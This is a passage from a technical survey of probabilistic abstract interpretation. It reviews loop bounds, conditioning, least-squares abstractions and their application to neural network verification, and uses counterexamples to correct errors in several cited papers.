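Their Example 18 contains a step that doesn't hold in general. The example concerns the probability that an invariant I, a condition on states, holds throughout a run. For a sequence C₁; C₂, they multiply the probability for C₁ by the probability for C₂, giving only "Probability theory" as the reason. The multiplication requires the two events to be independent.

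The statement skip, which does nothing, shows the problem. The rule in the same example gives skip the probability that the initial state satisfies I. If this is 1/2, the product for skip; skip is 1/4. But the correct answer is 1/2, because running skip twice has the same effect as running it once.

In this case the product is too low, which would still be safe as a lower bound, but it can also be too high. Suppose a and b are initially 0 and x is a fair coin, 0 or 1. Let C₁ be a := x, let C₂ be b := 1 − x, and let I be the property that a and b are both 0. Each statement on its own preserves I with probability 1/2, so the product is 1/4. Together they never preserve it, because C₁ breaks it if x is 1 and C₂ breaks it if x is 0.

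The same problem would arise in a network. In the running example, the sum s1 is at most 1 with probability 7/8. The next layer computes h1 = max(0, s1), which is at most 1 in the same cases. The probability that both hold is therefore 7/8, but multiplying the two probabilities gives 49/64. All the randomness comes from the inputs, so conditions on successive layers are generally dependent.

A correct rule must account for the state in which C₁ ends. Cousot and Monerau do this elsewhere in the paper by summing over the intermediate states to derive the backward rule for a sequence. Di Pierro and Wiklicky multiply probabilities one trace at a time, and join two traces only if the first ends in the state where the second begins. In their example, a program sets x to 0 with probability p and to 1 otherwise. If x is 0, it then sets y to 0 with probability q and to 1 otherwise. If x is 1, it sets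 y to 0. The three traces have probabilities pq, p(1 − q) and 1 − p, which sum to 1.

The error in Example 18 doesn't affect the three abstractions or the lifting of fixed layers, since none of them uses the product rule.

### When an opponent can foresee the coins

Drawing the scenario first also affects what a nondeterministic choice can depend on. Wang, Hoffmann and Reps (2018), in *PMAF*, consider a program that chooses between two identical branches in an unknown way. Each branch flips a fair coin and returns 1 or 2. One would expect the result to average 1.5 whichever branch the program takes.

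In the scenario semantics, however, each branch has its own coin, and the oracle flips both in advance. Both coins give 1 with probability 1/4, and both give 2 with probability 1/4. They differ with probability 1/2, and the nondeterministic choice then decides the result. The average can therefore be anything from 1.25 to 1.75. This range is correct if an opponent can know both results before choosing a branch, but too wide otherwise.

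Wang and colleagues conclude that every analysis based on the framework has this limitation. But since Cousot and Monerau don't fix Ω, one can model the program with a single coin that both branches share. The result in each scenario then doesn't depend on the choice of branch, and the average is exactly 1.5. This only works if the branches' outcomes match. If heads means 1 in one branch and 2 in the other, sharing the coin widens the range of the average to [1, 2]. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by resolving the nondeterministic choice before flipping the coins.

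Adje, Bouissou and colleagues (2013), in *Static Analysis of Programs with Imprecise Probabilistic Inputs*, object to the set of scenarios Ω, which they take to be the set of infinite sequences of coin flips. A normally distributed input would then need code that turns coin flips into a normal random number, and the analyser would have to analyse this code precisely enough to give a useful result. Choosing the real line with a normal distribution as Ω avoids this problem.

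The objection is stronger when the distribution is only partly known. Adje and colleagues give the example of a sensor reading that is uniform on [−A, A], where A is an unknown number between 0 and 0.2 that can change from one reading to the next. The framework can represent a reading as A·u, with u uniform on [−1, 1], but this requires a different function for every A. Adje and colleagues instead work directly with bounds on the cumulative distribution function.

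### From framework to working analysers

Cousot and Monerau did not implement their framework. Their paper and the accompanying talk leave implementation and experiments to future work. They also conjecture that the framework can express other methods, including Monniaux's. Di Pierro and Wiklicky deny that it includes their own least-squares approach.

The framework has nevertheless remained influential. In *Newtonian Program Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* (2023), Wang and Reps name it as one of two prominent frameworks for analysing probabilistic programs, but note that it doesn't support recursion. The other is PMAF, for which Wang and colleagues did provide a working prototype.

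In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) describe their verifier ApproxLine as an instance of Cousot and Monerau's framework. They believe it is the first application of probabilistic abstract interpretation to neural networks. ApproxLine starts with a straight line between two points in the input space of an image generator. Moving along the line gradually turns one image into another, for example a face looking left into the same face looking right. The scenario is a random position on the line, and the question is how often a classifier classifies the resulting image correctly.

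ApproxLine represents the possible values in each layer by a list of weighted line segments and boxes. The distribution on a segment is uniform, so the analysis can compute exactly where its mass lies, but the distribution within a box is unknown. An affine layer maps segments to segments, and a ReLU layer cuts a segment wherever a neuron changes sign and divides its weight in proportion to length. When there are too many segments, the verifier replaces some of them with a box that carries their total weight.

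In their small example, the line has become a chain of four segments with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. ReLU cuts two of them in half, making six. The verifier then replaces the first five with one box of weight 0.6. After the last layer, this box lies entirely in the region where the classifier is correct, while the remaining segment lies only partly in it. The classifier is therefore correct with probability at least 0.6, and measuring the part of the segment inside the region would improve this bound.

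Mirman and colleagues tested the method on a generator and a classifier with nearly 100,000 neurons in total, using 100 pairs of celebrity photographs. The guaranteed bounds on the average probability were less than 0.002 apart, and the analysis took under 30 seconds. An exact analysis often ran out of memory, and sampling to the same precision often exceeded the 60-second limit. In another test, they gradually added a moustache to a face and proved that the classifier correctly answered "no beard" for between 83.522% and 83.528% of the transition.

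This precision depends on the input lying on a line. If the input came from a square, ReLU would cut polygons instead of segments. For a distribution over whole images, it would cut the same kind of high-dimensional polyhedra that limit Monniaux's backward analysis.

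## Loops and conditioning, which programs have and feed-forward networks lack

Loops and observations are the hardest constructs to analyse in probabilistic programs. A loop repeats a statement an unknown number of times, so its result is an infinite sum of measures. An observation discards the runs inconsistent with the evidence, so the analyser must divide by a probability for which it has only an approximation.

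### One abstract object for infinitely many passes

For a loop with test b and body e, Monniaux replaces Kozen's sum with the limit of a repeated operation. Let μ be the measure before the loop and define

ψ(ν) = μ + ⟦e⟧(T_b ν).

Applying ψ n times to the zero measure gives a measure μₙ, which is the sum of the measures that reach the loop test on the first n visits. The loop's output is the limit of μₙ restricted to the states that fail the test.

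For the earlier loop, which flips a coin until x is 1, the successive measures are δ₀, 1.5·δ₀ + 0.5·δ₁ and 1.75·δ₀ + 0.75·δ₁, and the limit is 2·δ₀ + δ₁. The part that exits the loop is δ₁, as expected.

An analyser can bound this limit by looking for an abstract object a such that ψ maps γ(a) into itself. If γ(a) contains some μₙ, it contains all the later ones. Suppose a bounds the weight of state 0 by A and the weight of state 1 by B. Applying ψ once changes these bounds to 1 + A/2 and A/2. The new bounds are no larger than the old ones if A is at least 2 and B is at least A/2. The pair (3, 1.5) meets both conditions, while (1.9, 1) fails the first.

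The set γ(a) must also contain the limit, which is why Monniaux requires it to be topologically closed. For example, every μₙ satisfies the condition "state 1 has weight less than 1", but the limit does not. Monniaux's lists use only bounds of the form "at most", which still hold in the limit.

Two details in the paper need correcting. The formal definition of the domain limits every weight to 1, but the weight of a state at the loop test is the average number of visits to it, which is 2 for state 0 here. The analyser can cap weights at 1 only after the exit, because each run leaves the loop at most once. The final formula for loops also joins the initial object with the result of the next pass, whereas the derivation adds them. A join must cover each of the two measures but need not cover their sum. With a join, the analysis of the coin loop could settle on a weight of 1/2 for state 1, because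 no single pass contributes more, although the true weight is 1.

### Widening sets and weights

Repeating ψ on the abstract bounds gives weights of 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on for state 0, without ever reaching a closed object. Widening forces the iteration to end by jumping to a larger bound. In a classical analysis, an analyser that has computed the intervals [1, 1], [1, 2], [1, 3] and [1, 4] may try [1, ∞) next. Monniaux applies the same idea to weights. If a set stays the same while its weight keeps rising, the analyser tries a somewhat larger weight. If both grow, it can widen the set and keep the latest weight.

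In the coin loop, a jump from 1.75 to 3 succeeds, as one more application of ψ confirms. The analyser can then tighten the bounds by continuing to apply ψ, from (3, 1.5) to (2.5, 1.5) and then to (2.25, 1.25). But if a loop makes infinitely many passes on average, no finite bound on the weight of the continuing states is closed. Monniaux calls the design of widenings experimental, and he had not yet tested these widenings on realistic programs.

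### Why no number of passes suits every input

One might hope to avoid widening by running the loop a large, fixed number of times and ignoring the rest. Monniaux gives a short program for which this fails, where x starts between 0 and 1:

```
while x <= 0.5 do
    x := 2 * x
```

Every positive x eventually exceeds 0.5, so the loop always ends. If x is uniform on (0, 1], the weight still in the loop after n passes is 2⁻ⁿ⁻¹, which is less than 0.001 after nine passes. For any fixed input measure, the partial sums converge to the true output on every measurable set.

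But for every n, there is an input measure of weight 1 for which the loop produces no output in the first n passes. If all the weight lies in (0, 2⁻ⁿ⁻¹], then x is still at most 0.5 after n doublings, so the partial sum gives an output of weight 0, while the true output has weight 1. The norm of an operator measures its worst case over all inputs of weight 1, so the partial sums stay at distance 1 from the loop's operator and do not converge in norm. A bound on the unfinished part must therefore depend on the input distribution.

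### Unrolling the loop and bounding the rest

Cousot and Monerau propose such a bound for a loop that always ends. The analyser follows the first N passes and allows for any outcome in the runs that haven't finished by then, whose total probability it bounds by p(N). It can fix N in advance or continue until p(N) falls below a chosen threshold.

They introduce p(i) as the probability of entering the loop again after i passes, but their formula uses it as the probability of exactly i passes. They then assume that p(i) decreases and conclude that the terms after N have total probability at most p(N).

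The probability of exactly i passes, even if it decreases with i, need not bound the probability of more than i passes. Suppose a loop stops before each pass with probability 1/10. The probability of exactly i passes is 0.1 · 0.9ⁱ, which decreases with i and is about 0.039 for i = 9. But the probability of more than nine passes is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349, which is nine times as large. The bound would hold if each probability were at most half the one before, as in the coin loop.

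If p(N) instead means the probability that the loop makes more than N passes, the bound is correct without any assumption about how fast p(N) decreases. The range can also be narrower than the one they give, which extends by p(N) above and below the probability computed from the first N passes. Stopping the loop early can leave out runs but never adds any, so the true probability of a final result can't be lower than the computed one.

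### Dividing by an uncertain probability

Conditioning on an observation B keeps the runs in which B holds and rescales their total weight to 1:

P(A | B) = P(A ∩ B) / P(B).

Suppose we learn that the running example returned a y above 1, and want to know how likely it is that x1 was above 1/2. Every such x1 gives y > 1, so the numerator is P(x1 > 1/2) = 1/4. With four boxes, Monniaux's domain bounds the denominator by 1/2, while its exact value is 5/16:

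- dividing the upper bounds gives (1/4) / (1/2) = 1/2
- the exact answer is (1/4) / (5/16) = 4/5

A sound upper bound on a conditional probability needs a lower bound on the probability of the observation, which is the denominator. Dividing by an upper bound instead can make the quotient too small, so the result is not a sound upper bound.

An analysis can also tighten the bound by using the fact that the numerator, P(A ∩ B), is part of the denominator, P(B). If P(A ∩ B) is at most u and the rest of B has probability at least l, then P(A | B) is at most u/(u + l). In the example, u is 1/4, so an analysis that proves l = 0.05 gets an upper bound of about 0.83. Even l = 0 gives a bound of 1 rather than something larger.

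### Probabilistic polyhedra

*Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge-based Security Policies using Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (Mardziel, Magill and colleagues, 2013) presents an abstract domain built for this purpose. Its software agent answers advertisers' questions about a user's private data, but refuses if an answer could make the data too easy to guess. The agent needs upper bounds on conditional probabilities, because it could reveal too much if it underestimated what an advertiser knows.

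A probabilistic polyhedron consists of a convex polyhedron and lower and upper bounds on the number of its integer points with positive probability, the probability of each such point, and their total mass.

In their example, the advertiser initially considers 13,505 birth dates equally likely, 365 days in each of 37 years. It asks whether the user's birthday falls in a certain week and learns that it doesn't. It then asks whether the user reaches a round age such as 30 or 40 this year. The program always answers "yes" if so, and answers "yes" with probability 1/10 if not. After a "yes", an exact description needs 18 polyhedra, but the agent can merge them into two, one for the days before the excluded week and one for the days after it.

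The first of the two covers 9,620 dates. Each has a probability between 1/135,050 and 10/135,050, and their total mass is 26/185, or about 0.141. The other has a mass of about 0.053. To bound the advertiser's best guess, the agent divides the largest probability of a single date by the smallest possible total mass, which gives about 0.0004, well below the user's limit of 0.05. Without the division, the result would be about five times too low. The agent rescales only when it must decide about a question, which saves time and preserves precision.

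The agent's decision whether to answer must not depend on the secret. If the agent refused only when the true answer was revealing, the refusal would give the answer away. So it refuses whenever some possible secret would lead to an answer that breaks the limit.

Replacing general polyhedra with intervals or octagons made the analysis much faster on the benchmarks tested, with little or no loss of precision. Loops remained difficult, and Calderón Trilla, Hicks and colleagues (2020) still discuss them as a problem in *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation: Sound Inference and Application to Privacy*.

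### Running a program on intervals of random numbers

*Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Beutner, Ong and Zaiser, 2022) handles recursion and continuous distributions as well. As in Kozen's stream semantics, a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 determines a run. The paper's tool, GuBPI, replaces each number in the list with an interval, then computes one interval for the result and another for the run's weight, which measures how well the run fits the observations.

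Their main example concerns a pedestrian who starts at most 3 km from home and takes steps of at most 1 km in random directions until reaching it. A step counter, with a standard deviation of 0.1 km, shows 1.1 km, and the task is to infer where the walk started. In one group of runs, the pedestrian starts 0.30 to 0.33 km from home, walks 0.20 to 0.25 km away from it and then 0.70 to 0.75 km toward it. These walks cover between 0.9 and 1.0 km, so the density of the observed reading lies between 0.54 and 2.42. Multiplying these limits by the probability of the group gives lower and upper bounds on its contribution.

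The lower bound on an event's weight is the sum of the lower contributions of groups whose results all lie in the event, and the upper bound is the sum of the upper contributions of all groups that might reach it. Dividing by bounds on the total weight then gives sound bounds on the event's normalized probability.

Two standard sampling methods gave conflicting results on this example. GuBPI's bounds were consistent with the results of importance sampling but ruled out those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in the programming system Pyro. Zaiser and colleagues later traced the error to Pyro's undocumented assumption that every run draws the same number of random values.

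### Bounds for discrete programs with loops

Zaiser, Murawski and Ong (2024), in *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops*, combine unrolling with conditioning. After some number of passes, let ℓ(S) be the weight known to end in a set S, f the weight of the runs known to contradict an observation, and r the residual mass, whose fate is unknown. Their bounds are

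ℓ(S) / (1 − f) ≤ P(S | observations) ≤ (ℓ(S) + r) / (1 − f − r).

They know of no earlier description of bounding the residual mass, but Cousot and Monerau's 2012 unrolling is based on the same idea. Their own version has a correct tail and adds an observation.

They illustrate it with a puzzle in which someone throws a die until it shows a six. Given that every throw is even, the expected number of throws is 1.5, not 3, because long sequences are less likely to contain only even numbers. After three unrollings, f is 2/3, r is 1/9 and the weight for a single throw is 1/6. The formula then puts the conditional probability of a single throw between 1/2 and 5/4. The exact value is 2/3.

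The upper bound exceeds 1 because it counts the residual mass r of unfinished runs twice, once as ending in S and once as contradicting the observation. Counting it once gives (ℓ(S) + r)/(1 − f), which is 5/6 here and sound in general. Both bounds become exact in the limit if the program ends with probability 1.

A residual mass can't bound an average from above, because the unfinished runs might return arbitrarily large numbers. The second method of Zaiser and colleagues therefore looks for a measure ν that is at least as large as μ everywhere and shrinks with each pass:

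⟦e⟧(T_b ν) ≤ c·ν for some c < 1.

The loop's output is then at most T_¬b(ν)/(1 − c). This is a special case of Monniaux's closed object, because ψ maps every measure below ν/(1 − c) to a measure that is also below ν/(1 − c). The method considers only measures whose weights eventually fall by a constant factor from one number to the next. Finding ν then means solving a system of polynomial inequalities, which a numerical solver can handle without widening. The tool, Diabolo, checks the solution in exact arithmetic.

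Suppose a program flips a fair coin until the first tails and counts the heads. The mean count is 1, but the best upper bound of this kind without unrolling the loop is 11.09. Unrolling 30 iterations lowers the bound to 1.006.

To test how often such bounds exist, Zaiser and colleagues searched the repositories of three other tools for programs with loops. They left out those that their language can't express, such as programs that need continuous distributions, and added 14 of their own, for a total of 43. Diabolo found bounds for 37, each within three seconds. That includes 24 of the 29 programs from other repositories. For five of the failures no such bound exists, and the sixth exceeded the limit of five minutes. With unrolling, most bounds on the mean were tight, but random walks were harder:

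| Quantity | True mean | Guaranteed range |
|---|---|---|
| Throws in the die puzzle | 1.5 | 1.499 to 1.501 |
| Draws to collect five different coupons | 11.417 | 11.41 to 11.56 |
| Steps in a biased random walk | 2 | 1.999 to 2.542 |
| The three-dimensional version of the walk | unknown | 9.443 to 685,000 |

The residual-mass method was between 120 and 200,000 times faster than GuBPI on three programs when both were set up to produce the same bounds, partly because GuBPI is built for a more general language. For the die puzzle, GuBPI took 156 seconds and Diabolo took less than a millisecond.

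### What a feed-forward network avoids

A feed-forward network has no loops, so its analyser needs no closed object or widening. Its layers also don't condition on observations, so they never rescale a measure.

A question about the network can still require a division. One measure of fairness, the disparate impact ratio, divides the rate at which a classifier accepts members of a minority by the rate for the majority. Under a common rule in the United States, this ratio should not fall below 0.8. If an analysis puts the first rate between 0.42 and 0.45 and the second between 0.50 and 0.52, the ratio is at least 0.42/0.52, or about 0.81, so the classifier satisfies the rule. But this division happens only once, after the last layer.

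These methods are difficult to apply to networks because networks have many variables. Beutner and colleagues report that GuBPI struggles when a program draws many random values, because it divides each value's range into pieces and has to consider combinations of them. In a network with random inputs, every input is such a value. Diabolo's geometric bounds also lose most of the dependence between variables. For example, when a program raises two counters together and then lowers them together to zero, Diabolo can prove only that the final value's mean is at most 0.007, although the value is always 0. This loss could be a problem in networks, where thousands of neurons may depend on the same inputs.

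## The closest linear approximation: Di Pierro and Wiklicky

Some uses of program analysis don't need guaranteed bounds. A compiler that decides which branch to optimise can work with a good estimate, because a wrong guess wastes time but doesn't change the program's results. *Concurrent constraint programming* (Di Pierro and Wiklicky, 2000) introduced a method suited to such uses and called it probabilistic abstract interpretation, twelve years before Cousot and Monerau gave their own framework the same name. The method treats distributions as vectors and an abstraction as a linear map. The abstract program is the linear map closest to the real program.

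### Grouping states and spreading the mass back

If a program has n states, a distribution is a vector of n weights. An abstraction A maps it linearly to a shorter vector, for example by grouping the states into cells and adding up the weights in each cell. With states 1 and 2 in one cell and state 3 in another,

A(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ + x₂, x₃).

This map has no inverse, since many distributions have the same cell weights. Di Pierro and Wiklicky therefore use its Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, the unique linear map G for which

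A ∘ G = P_A and G ∘ A = P_G.

Here P_A and P_G are the orthogonal projections onto the ranges of A and G. An orthogonal projection onto a subspace sends each vector to the nearest point in that subspace.

In the example, A can produce any pair of cell weights, so A ∘ G must leave every pair unchanged. The map that meets both conditions is G(a₁, a₂) = (a₁/2, a₁/2, a₂). It turns the cell weights (0.6, 0.4) into (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), even if the original distribution was (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). This is the closest vector to the original whose first two entries are equal. In general, G divides each cell's weight equally among its states.

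The two maps satisfy A ∘ G ∘ A = A and G ∘ A ∘ G = G, as the functions of a Galois connection do. But the concretization γ returns everything an abstract object may stand for, whereas G returns a single vector.

For a program step f, written as a linear operator on distributions, the abstract transformer is

f# = A ∘ f ∘ G.

It spreads the mass evenly within each cell, runs the step and groups the result again. If the output has different cells, another grouping A′ replaces A on the left.

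The abstract program f# doesn't distinguish between states in the same cell, so it returns the same cell weights for all of them. These are the average of the cell weights that the original program produces when started from each state in the cell. f# is closest in the sense that this average has the smallest total squared distance from the individual results. The average counts every state in the cell equally, even if the program reaches some more often than others.

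Di Pierro, Sotin and Wiklicky (2008) give a simple case in *Relational Analysis and Precision via Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation*. If the abstraction discards the value of x, the test "x is even" becomes a fair coin toss. They point out that this assumes a uniform distribution for x.

### Precision as a number

Di Pierro and Wiklicky call such analyses "possibly unsafe but maximally precise" and recommend them for speculative optimisation and for studying trade-offs. Their main argument is that a vector space has distances, so one can calculate how much an abstraction loses. With classical theory, one can only rank abstractions as more or less precise, and often two abstractions cannot be ranked at all.

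Suppose a program executes x := y, where both variables can be 1 or 2. One analysis returns each variable's range, which wrongly allows x = 1 and y = 2. Another returns the equation x = y, which wrongly allows both variables to be 3. Neither result contains the other, so the classical order can't rank them. *Measuring the Precision of Abstract Interpretations*, a 2001 paper by Di Pierro and Wiklicky, proposed comparing abstractions numerically instead.

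Di Pierro and colleagues also give two joint distributions in which x and y are each 1 with probability 0.7. The last row below shows what the pseudo-inverse returns if the abstraction keeps only the separate distributions of x and y:

| Distribution | x = 1, y = 1 | x = 1, y = 2 | x = 2, y = 1 | x = 2, y = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always equal | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Nearly independent | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
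| Reconstruction | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The reconstruction is 0.5 away from the first row and 0.1 away from the second, so the abstraction loses five times as much when the variables are always equal.

This reconstruction is not always a probability distribution. If each variable is 1 with probability 0.1, the pseudo-inverse assigns a weight of −0.15 to the event that both are 1. Grouping states into cells avoids this problem, because G then has no negative entries.

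The precision of sound analyses can also be measured numerically. *A Formal Framework to Measure the Incompleteness of Abstract Interpretations* (Campion, Urban and Dalla Preda, 2023) defines such a measure using a generalised notion of distance. *A Logic for the Imprecision of Abstract Interpretations* (Campion, Dalla Preda and colleagues, 2026) studies how imprecision propagates through an analysis. Being able to measure precision is therefore a weaker reason to give up soundness than it was in 2001.

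### Learning a model from noisy runs

Another argument for least squares is that it can start from measurements. A sound analysis needs a correct description of the program, but Di Pierro and Wiklicky also want to use measurements of its runs, which contain errors. For instance, an attacker may try to work out one bit of a secret key from noisy timings of an encryption step.

They test the idea on a process that switches between states 0 and 1. It stays in state 0 with probability p and in state 1 with probability q. If p and q can each be 0, 1/2 or 1, and the process can start in either state, there are 18 models. Each model gives a distribution over the 1,024 possible sequences of ten states. These distributions form a matrix, and its pseudo-inverse converts observed frequencies into weights for the models.

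In 10,000 simulated runs with p and q both 0, the process alternated forever from a random starting state. Without noise, the method gave each of the two correct models a weight of 1/2. Noise of strength 0.01 lowered these weights to 0.48. Noise of strength 0.1 lowered them to 0.33, and the weights of wrong models then ranged from −0.12 to 0.18.

Di Pierro and Wiklicky justify the estimate with the Gauss–Markov theorem, which shows that least squares gives the linear unbiased estimate with the smallest variance. The version they cite requires the models' distributions to be linearly independent, but these are not. A process that starts in state 0 and never leaves it produces the same sequence for all three values of q. No data can distinguish these three models, and the pseudo-inverse divides the weight equally among them. The two models in the simulation don't have this problem.

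### One answer for two different distributions

Estimates of this kind don't bound the true probability, as a small calculation shows. We group the integers from −3 to 3 by sign into the cells {−3, −2, −1}, {0} and {1, 2, 3}. The program adds two independent inputs, and we want the probability that the sum is positive.

Suppose each input is −3 or 1 with equal chance. The sum is positive only if both inputs are 1, which has probability 1/4. If each input is −1 or 3 instead, the sum is positive unless both are −1, so the probability is 3/4.

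Both cases have the same abstraction, in which each input is negative or positive with probability 1/2. The four combinations of signs therefore have weight 1/4 each. Two positive inputs always have a positive sum, and two negative ones never do. For inputs with opposite signs, G spreads the mass evenly over nine pairs of numbers, of which three have a positive sum, three have sum 0 and three have a negative sum. The method therefore returns

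1/4 + 1/2 · 1/3 = 5/12

in both cases. This is too high by 1/6 in the first case and too low by 1/3 in the second.

The answer is correct on average but not in any single case. There are nine ways to choose one negative and one positive value for the inputs. The probability is 3/4 in three of them and 1/4 in the other six, so the mean is 5/12.

A sound analysis that starts from the same cell weights returns the interval [1/4, 3/4]. For the lower bound, it counts the pairs with opposite signs as never positive, and for the upper bound, as always positive. The two cases above reach these bounds, so no sound analysis could return a narrower interval from this abstraction.

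The least-squares result could be made sound by adding a certified error bound, which the pseudo-inverse doesn't supply. For a given pair with opposite signs, the true probability of a positive sum is 0 or 1, while f# returns 1/3. The estimate is therefore at most 1/3 too high or 2/3 too low on these pairs, which have half the total weight. Allowing for both errors widens 5/12 to the interval from 1/4 to 3/4 again.

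For continuous variables, "evenly" also depends on how the program represents a quantity. If all we know is that x lies in [0, 1], spreading the mass evenly gives x > 1/2 probability 1/2. If the program stores x² instead, the same event is x² > 1/4, which gets probability 3/4.

### Cousot and Monerau's objection and the reply

Cousot and Monerau object that this line of work doesn't keep the usual notion of soundness. They say it concerns expected behaviour, and that including it in their framework would require more permissive concretization functions. The sign example shows why. A natural concretization of a vector of cell weights is the set of all distributions with those weights. Under that concretization, the result 5/12 excludes both true answers, so the transformer isn't sound.

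They also say that some other frameworks, including this one, can't always recover classical abstract interpretation as a special case, as theirs can.

In 2016, Di Pierro and Wiklicky replied that they have a different aim. They agree that an average-case analysis is not guaranteed to "err on the safe side", but argue that worst-case results can be unrealistic. They also think the safety requirement prevents Cousot and Monerau's framework from using expected values and noisy observations.

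Di Pierro and Wiklicky construct a classical abstract interpretation from the probabilistic one by recording only which probabilities are nonzero. For cells with finitely many states, this works because f# sends some mass from one cell to another exactly when at least one state in the first leads to the second. A result of 0 or 1 is therefore reliable for every input distribution with the given cell weights, while values strictly between 0 and 1 have no such guarantee. In the sign example, the method correctly assigns probability 0 to a positive sum of two negative inputs.

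Di Pierro and Wiklicky also reject the idea that their semantics is just an abstraction of Cousot and Monerau's traces. Cousot and Monerau's formula collects the results of finished runs, so it yields Kozen's semantics, not the matrix of single steps. For the purely probabilistic language they consider, one can reconstruct the probability of every trace from this matrix, and vice versa.

### Abstracting a network layer by layer

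Zhang and Wiklicky (2026), in *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation*, apply the method to neural networks. They first presented this work at a workshop in 2024. They abstract each affine map and each activation function separately, then run the abstract transformers in order. To justify this, they state as Proposition 1, without proof, that

(g ∘ f)# = g# ∘ f#.

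This is false in general. A counterexample uses the cells {1, 2} and {3} again. Suppose f sends states 1 and 2 to 1, g sends 1 to 1 and 2 to 3, and both leave 3 unchanged. Running f and then g sends states 1 and 2 to state 1, so (g ∘ f)# keeps all the mass of the first cell in that cell.

The separate transformers give a different result. The first, f#, also keeps the mass in the first cell but doesn't record that all of it is now in state 1. The analysis therefore spreads the mass evenly over states 1 and 2 again before applying g, which moves half of it to state 3. If the program repeats both steps ten times, the chained analysis puts only 1/1024 of the mass in the first cell, although the program never moves any of it out.

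Writing out the maps shows where the proof would fail:

g# ∘ f# = A ∘ g ∘ (G ∘ A) ∘ f ∘ G.

The map G ∘ A in the middle averages the weights within each cell. This averaging makes no difference if f already leaves the mass evenly spread within each cell, or if g sends all states of a cell to the same output cell. Otherwise it can change the result.

Earlier work by Di Pierro and Wiklicky relies on different rules, which do hold. The abstraction of a sum of operators is the sum of their abstractions, and the pseudo-inverse of a tensor product is the tensor product of the pseudo-inverses. These rules let them abstract their one-step matrix piece by piece. But for the same reason that Proposition 1 fails, applying the abstract matrix n times need not give the abstraction of n steps, a problem that sound transformers don't have.

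### Sign cells in a small network

The first worked example in Zhang and Wiklicky is a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. All weights are 1 and all biases are 0, so both hidden neurons compute max(0, x1 + x2). The inputs are independent and uniform on the integers from −3 to 3, and the abstraction records only signs.

The analysis returns probability 4/7 that both hidden neurons are 0 and 3/7 that both are positive. These probabilities are exact, since 21 of the 49 input pairs have a positive sum. The analysis succeeds because the inputs are uniform, so G restores their distribution without error, and because the sign of a ReLU's output depends only on the sign of its input, so chaining the transformers adds no error here.

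The hidden neurons perform the same addition as in the earlier sign example. If each input is −3 or 1 with equal chance, the neurons are positive with probability 1/4, but the analysis returns 5/12.

Zhang and Wiklicky also analyse a convolutional layer on an image of 4 × 4 pixels. Each of its nine outputs is the sum of two pixels minus the sum of the two pixels to their right, passed through ReLU. They find that each output is positive with probability 1/2, but give no joint distribution. If the pixels are independent and have the same continuous distribution, two horizontally adjacent outputs are both positive only if three successive pixel sums decrease from left to right. This has probability 1/6, whereas treating the outputs as independent would give 1/4.

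The running example shows the effect of chaining on a network with continuous inputs. The cells have side 1, with a separate cell for the value 0 after ReLU. The four input cells have weight 1/4 each, and spreading their mass evenly restores the uniform distribution. As before, the affine layer gives a square with corners (±2, 0) and (0, ±2). Four cells lie completely inside this square and get weight 1/8 each, while eight lie half inside and get 1/16 each. The next spreading step puts some of the mass of these eight cells outside the square, where the layer has no outputs.

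The errors inside the cells don't move any mass across y = 1, so the analysis returns the exact probability that y exceeds 1, which is 5/16. For y > 1.5, it returns 3/16 (about 0.188), but the true probability is 9/64 (about 0.141).

The exact answer for y > 1 also depends on the inputs being uniform. If each input is −0.1 or 0.1 with equal chance, y never exceeds 0.2. If each is −1 or 1, y exceeds 1 with probability 1/2. Each input cell has weight 1/4 in both cases, so the analysis still returns 5/16.

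### From zonotopes to grids

Zhang and Wiklicky also try zonotopes as abstract objects. In one example, four input points lie in a zonotope that contains seven integer points, so A copies four weights into a vector of length seven. The pseudo-inverse of this map recovers the four weights. Zhang and Wiklicky instead use a matrix whose entries are all 1/4, which replaces every distribution on the four points with the uniform one. This matrix violates the condition A ∘ G ∘ A = A, but the mistake has no visible effect because their example starts with a uniform distribution.

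A region of the plane contains infinitely many points, which would require infinite matrices. Zhang and Wiklicky therefore replace the plane with a grid of spacing 0.01, then group its points into squares of side 1. Each square contains 10,000 points, and its centre represents all of them. In their example, 49 centres replace 490,000 points, so the analyser evaluates the layer only 49 times.

This saving comes from a further approximation, which is to evaluate f only at the centre of each square, as if the whole square went to the same output cell. The transformer A ∘ f ∘ G itself spreads the mass over every point in a square, so it needs the value of f at each point.

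Applying this shortcut to the running example gives the following estimates, with Monniaux's upper bounds for comparison:

| Boxes in the input square | Estimate of P(y > 1) | Estimate of P(y ≥ 1) | Monniaux's upper bound on P(y > 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 16 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| 64 | 9/32 | 11/32 | 13/32 |

Since y equals 1 with probability 0, the true value for both events is 5/16. The estimates differ because the network maps some centres to exactly 1. They approach the true value as the boxes get smaller, but an analyst who sees only one estimate can't tell whether it is too high or too low.

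### The digit classifier

The only experiment in the grids paper uses a convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits. The network has eight layers and 887,530 parameters. Its input images have 784 pixels with 256 possible values each, so there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images.

Zhang and Wiklicky divide each image into 16 blocks of 7 × 7 pixels and make every block completely dark or completely bright. This leaves 2¹⁶, or 65,536, input patterns. They estimate how common each pattern is by converting the training images to patterns and counting them. They find that the network tends to associate a bright top-left corner with the digit 3, and a bright bottom-right corner with 2 or 9.

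The experiment shows how the classifier responds to coarse block patterns. It doesn't measure how often a real image gets the same label as its pattern. The two labels could often differ, because a few solid blocks retain little of the shape of a handwritten digit. One could measure how often they do by comparing the classifier's labels for the training images before and after the conversion.

Zhang and Wiklicky describe an abstraction of the inputs but not of the hidden layers, so the experiment doesn't test whether abstract layers compose. They also give no error for the resulting class probabilities. Their stated purpose is to find features and show how probability flows toward the predictions, not to prove robustness. They acknowledge that most of their examples have few dimensions, while real networks have many.

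### Fitted curves and clusters

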